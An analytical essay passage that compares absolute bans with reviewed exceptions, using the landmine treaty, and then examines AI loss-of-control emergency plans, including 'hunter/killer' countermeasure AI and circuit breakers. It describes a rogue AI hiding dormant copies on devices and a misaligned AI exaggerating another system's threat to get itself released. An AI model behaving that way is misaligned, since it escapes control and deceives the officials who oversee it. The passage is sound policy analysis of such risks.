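With an absolute ban, nobody has to judge emergencies. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that armies can agree on "no gas" more easily than on some gas, because allowing some would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom. An absolute ban is also easier to enforce, since an inspector who finds a chlorine shell does not have to ask what it is for. Under the absolute ban on landmines, member states have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

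A government that thinks it needs a banned weapon to survive can obey the ban, break it or leave the treaty. By 2026 Ukraine had broken the landmine ban and five other countries bordering Russia had left the treaty, perhaps partly because Article 20 would have prevented them from leaving once a war began. Leaving freed the five from the limits on making and exporting mines as well as on using them.

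An older agreement, the 1996 protocol on mines, allows anti-personnel mines if an army fences, marks and watches the minefield, or uses mines that destroy themselves. China, India, Russia and the United States joined this protocol but not the absolute ban, and the five countries that left the ban still belong to the protocol. Allowing for military need therefore brought in the countries with the largest arsenals, but it did not stop Russia from laying unmarked mines across Ukraine.

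Nobody can know whether an exception for stored mines would have kept Poland and Finland in the landmine treaty. Any other member that felt threatened could also have used the exception, and some would have. An absolute ban makes most sense where the harm is irreversible and people can protect themselves by other means, as soldiers can with gas masks. Where the authorities can withdraw a permission, a reviewed exception is usually better, because a frightened government can ask for one instead of leaving.

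### Emergency plans that would release another AI

After the attack on Hugging Face, companies and governments tightened the limits on AI agents. Some plans for a worse emergency would loosen those limits for at least one system by releasing an AI to fight another that is out of control.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly. Some would be accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. For these he proposes *circuit breakers*, automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already have them. In March 2020, American markets halted trading four times, for 15 minutes each time, before reopening. If a circuit breaker fails, he wants it to leave the AI disconnected.

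He proposes three levels of response to an AI that deliberately resists control, each requiring more senior approval than the last. At the first level, officials would increase monitoring, isolate particular systems and deploy "countermeasure AI". At the second, they would shut down networks and data centres. At the third, they would cut off power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

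The lowest level looks like the wrong place for countermeasure AI. Gruetzemacher discusses two ideas from Vermeer, a researcher at RAND. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down and delete a rogue system, but Gruetzemacher warns that it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. "Digital vermin" would multiply through computer networks and compete with the rogue system for resources. In a footnote, Gruetzemacher puts Vermeer's proposals one level higher, so the lowest level may refer to something tamer, but he does not explain the difference. He describes both tools as hypothetical and thinks they would be more useful for removing a rogue AI after people have contained it.

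A hunter would do badly on several of the six tests. Nobody can list its uses in advance if it has to follow its target anywhere, and software designed to spread may be impossible to recall. The emergency might also have no clear end. Gruetzemacher describes how a rogue system could hide dormant copies on people's devices and restart when restrictions are relaxed.

A misaligned system could exploit such a plan by exaggerating the threat from another AI to get itself deployed as the remedy. Fear of AI usually leads people to restrict AI, but here it would lead them to give an AI more freedom.

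Someone therefore has to check that the danger is real, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. He argues that the response should work even if both work poorly. That aim is sensible for a circuit breaker but dangerous for a hunter, because a false alarm could release it. He does require extremely high confidence before cutting off power, but accepts that officials are unlikely to reach it quickly.

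In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside validation. The paper recommends shared criteria for detection and says governments should protect whistleblowers at AI developers and consider mandatory reporting.

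The developer has to supply its records, but it should not be the only one to confirm the danger, because it may want to hide an accident or sell the remedy. A security agency that would gain new powers has a similar conflict of interest. A standing group of outside evaluators and network operators would be better placed to confirm the danger, if governments arranged its access in advance. The group should rely as far as possible on evidence that the suspect AI did not write, such as records of network traffic and power use, and victims' logs. AI could help search this material, provided the model is unrelated to the suspect AI and to the proposed countermeasure.

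The group might have only hours to decide, so the evidence it needs should depend on what officials want to do. Disconnecting a data centre is costly but reversible, so moderate evidence should be enough. Releasing an AI with fewer limits should require at least as much confidence as cutting off power. If the group cannot decide in time, officials should disconnect what they can and keep that AI contained.

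That rule could fail in the worst case, when a hostile AI has already spread beyond any data centre that people can shut down. A hunter might then be the only remedy, and it would work only if somebody had built and tested it beforehand. Until it was needed, its owners would have to store it and keep thieves and other AI systems away from it.
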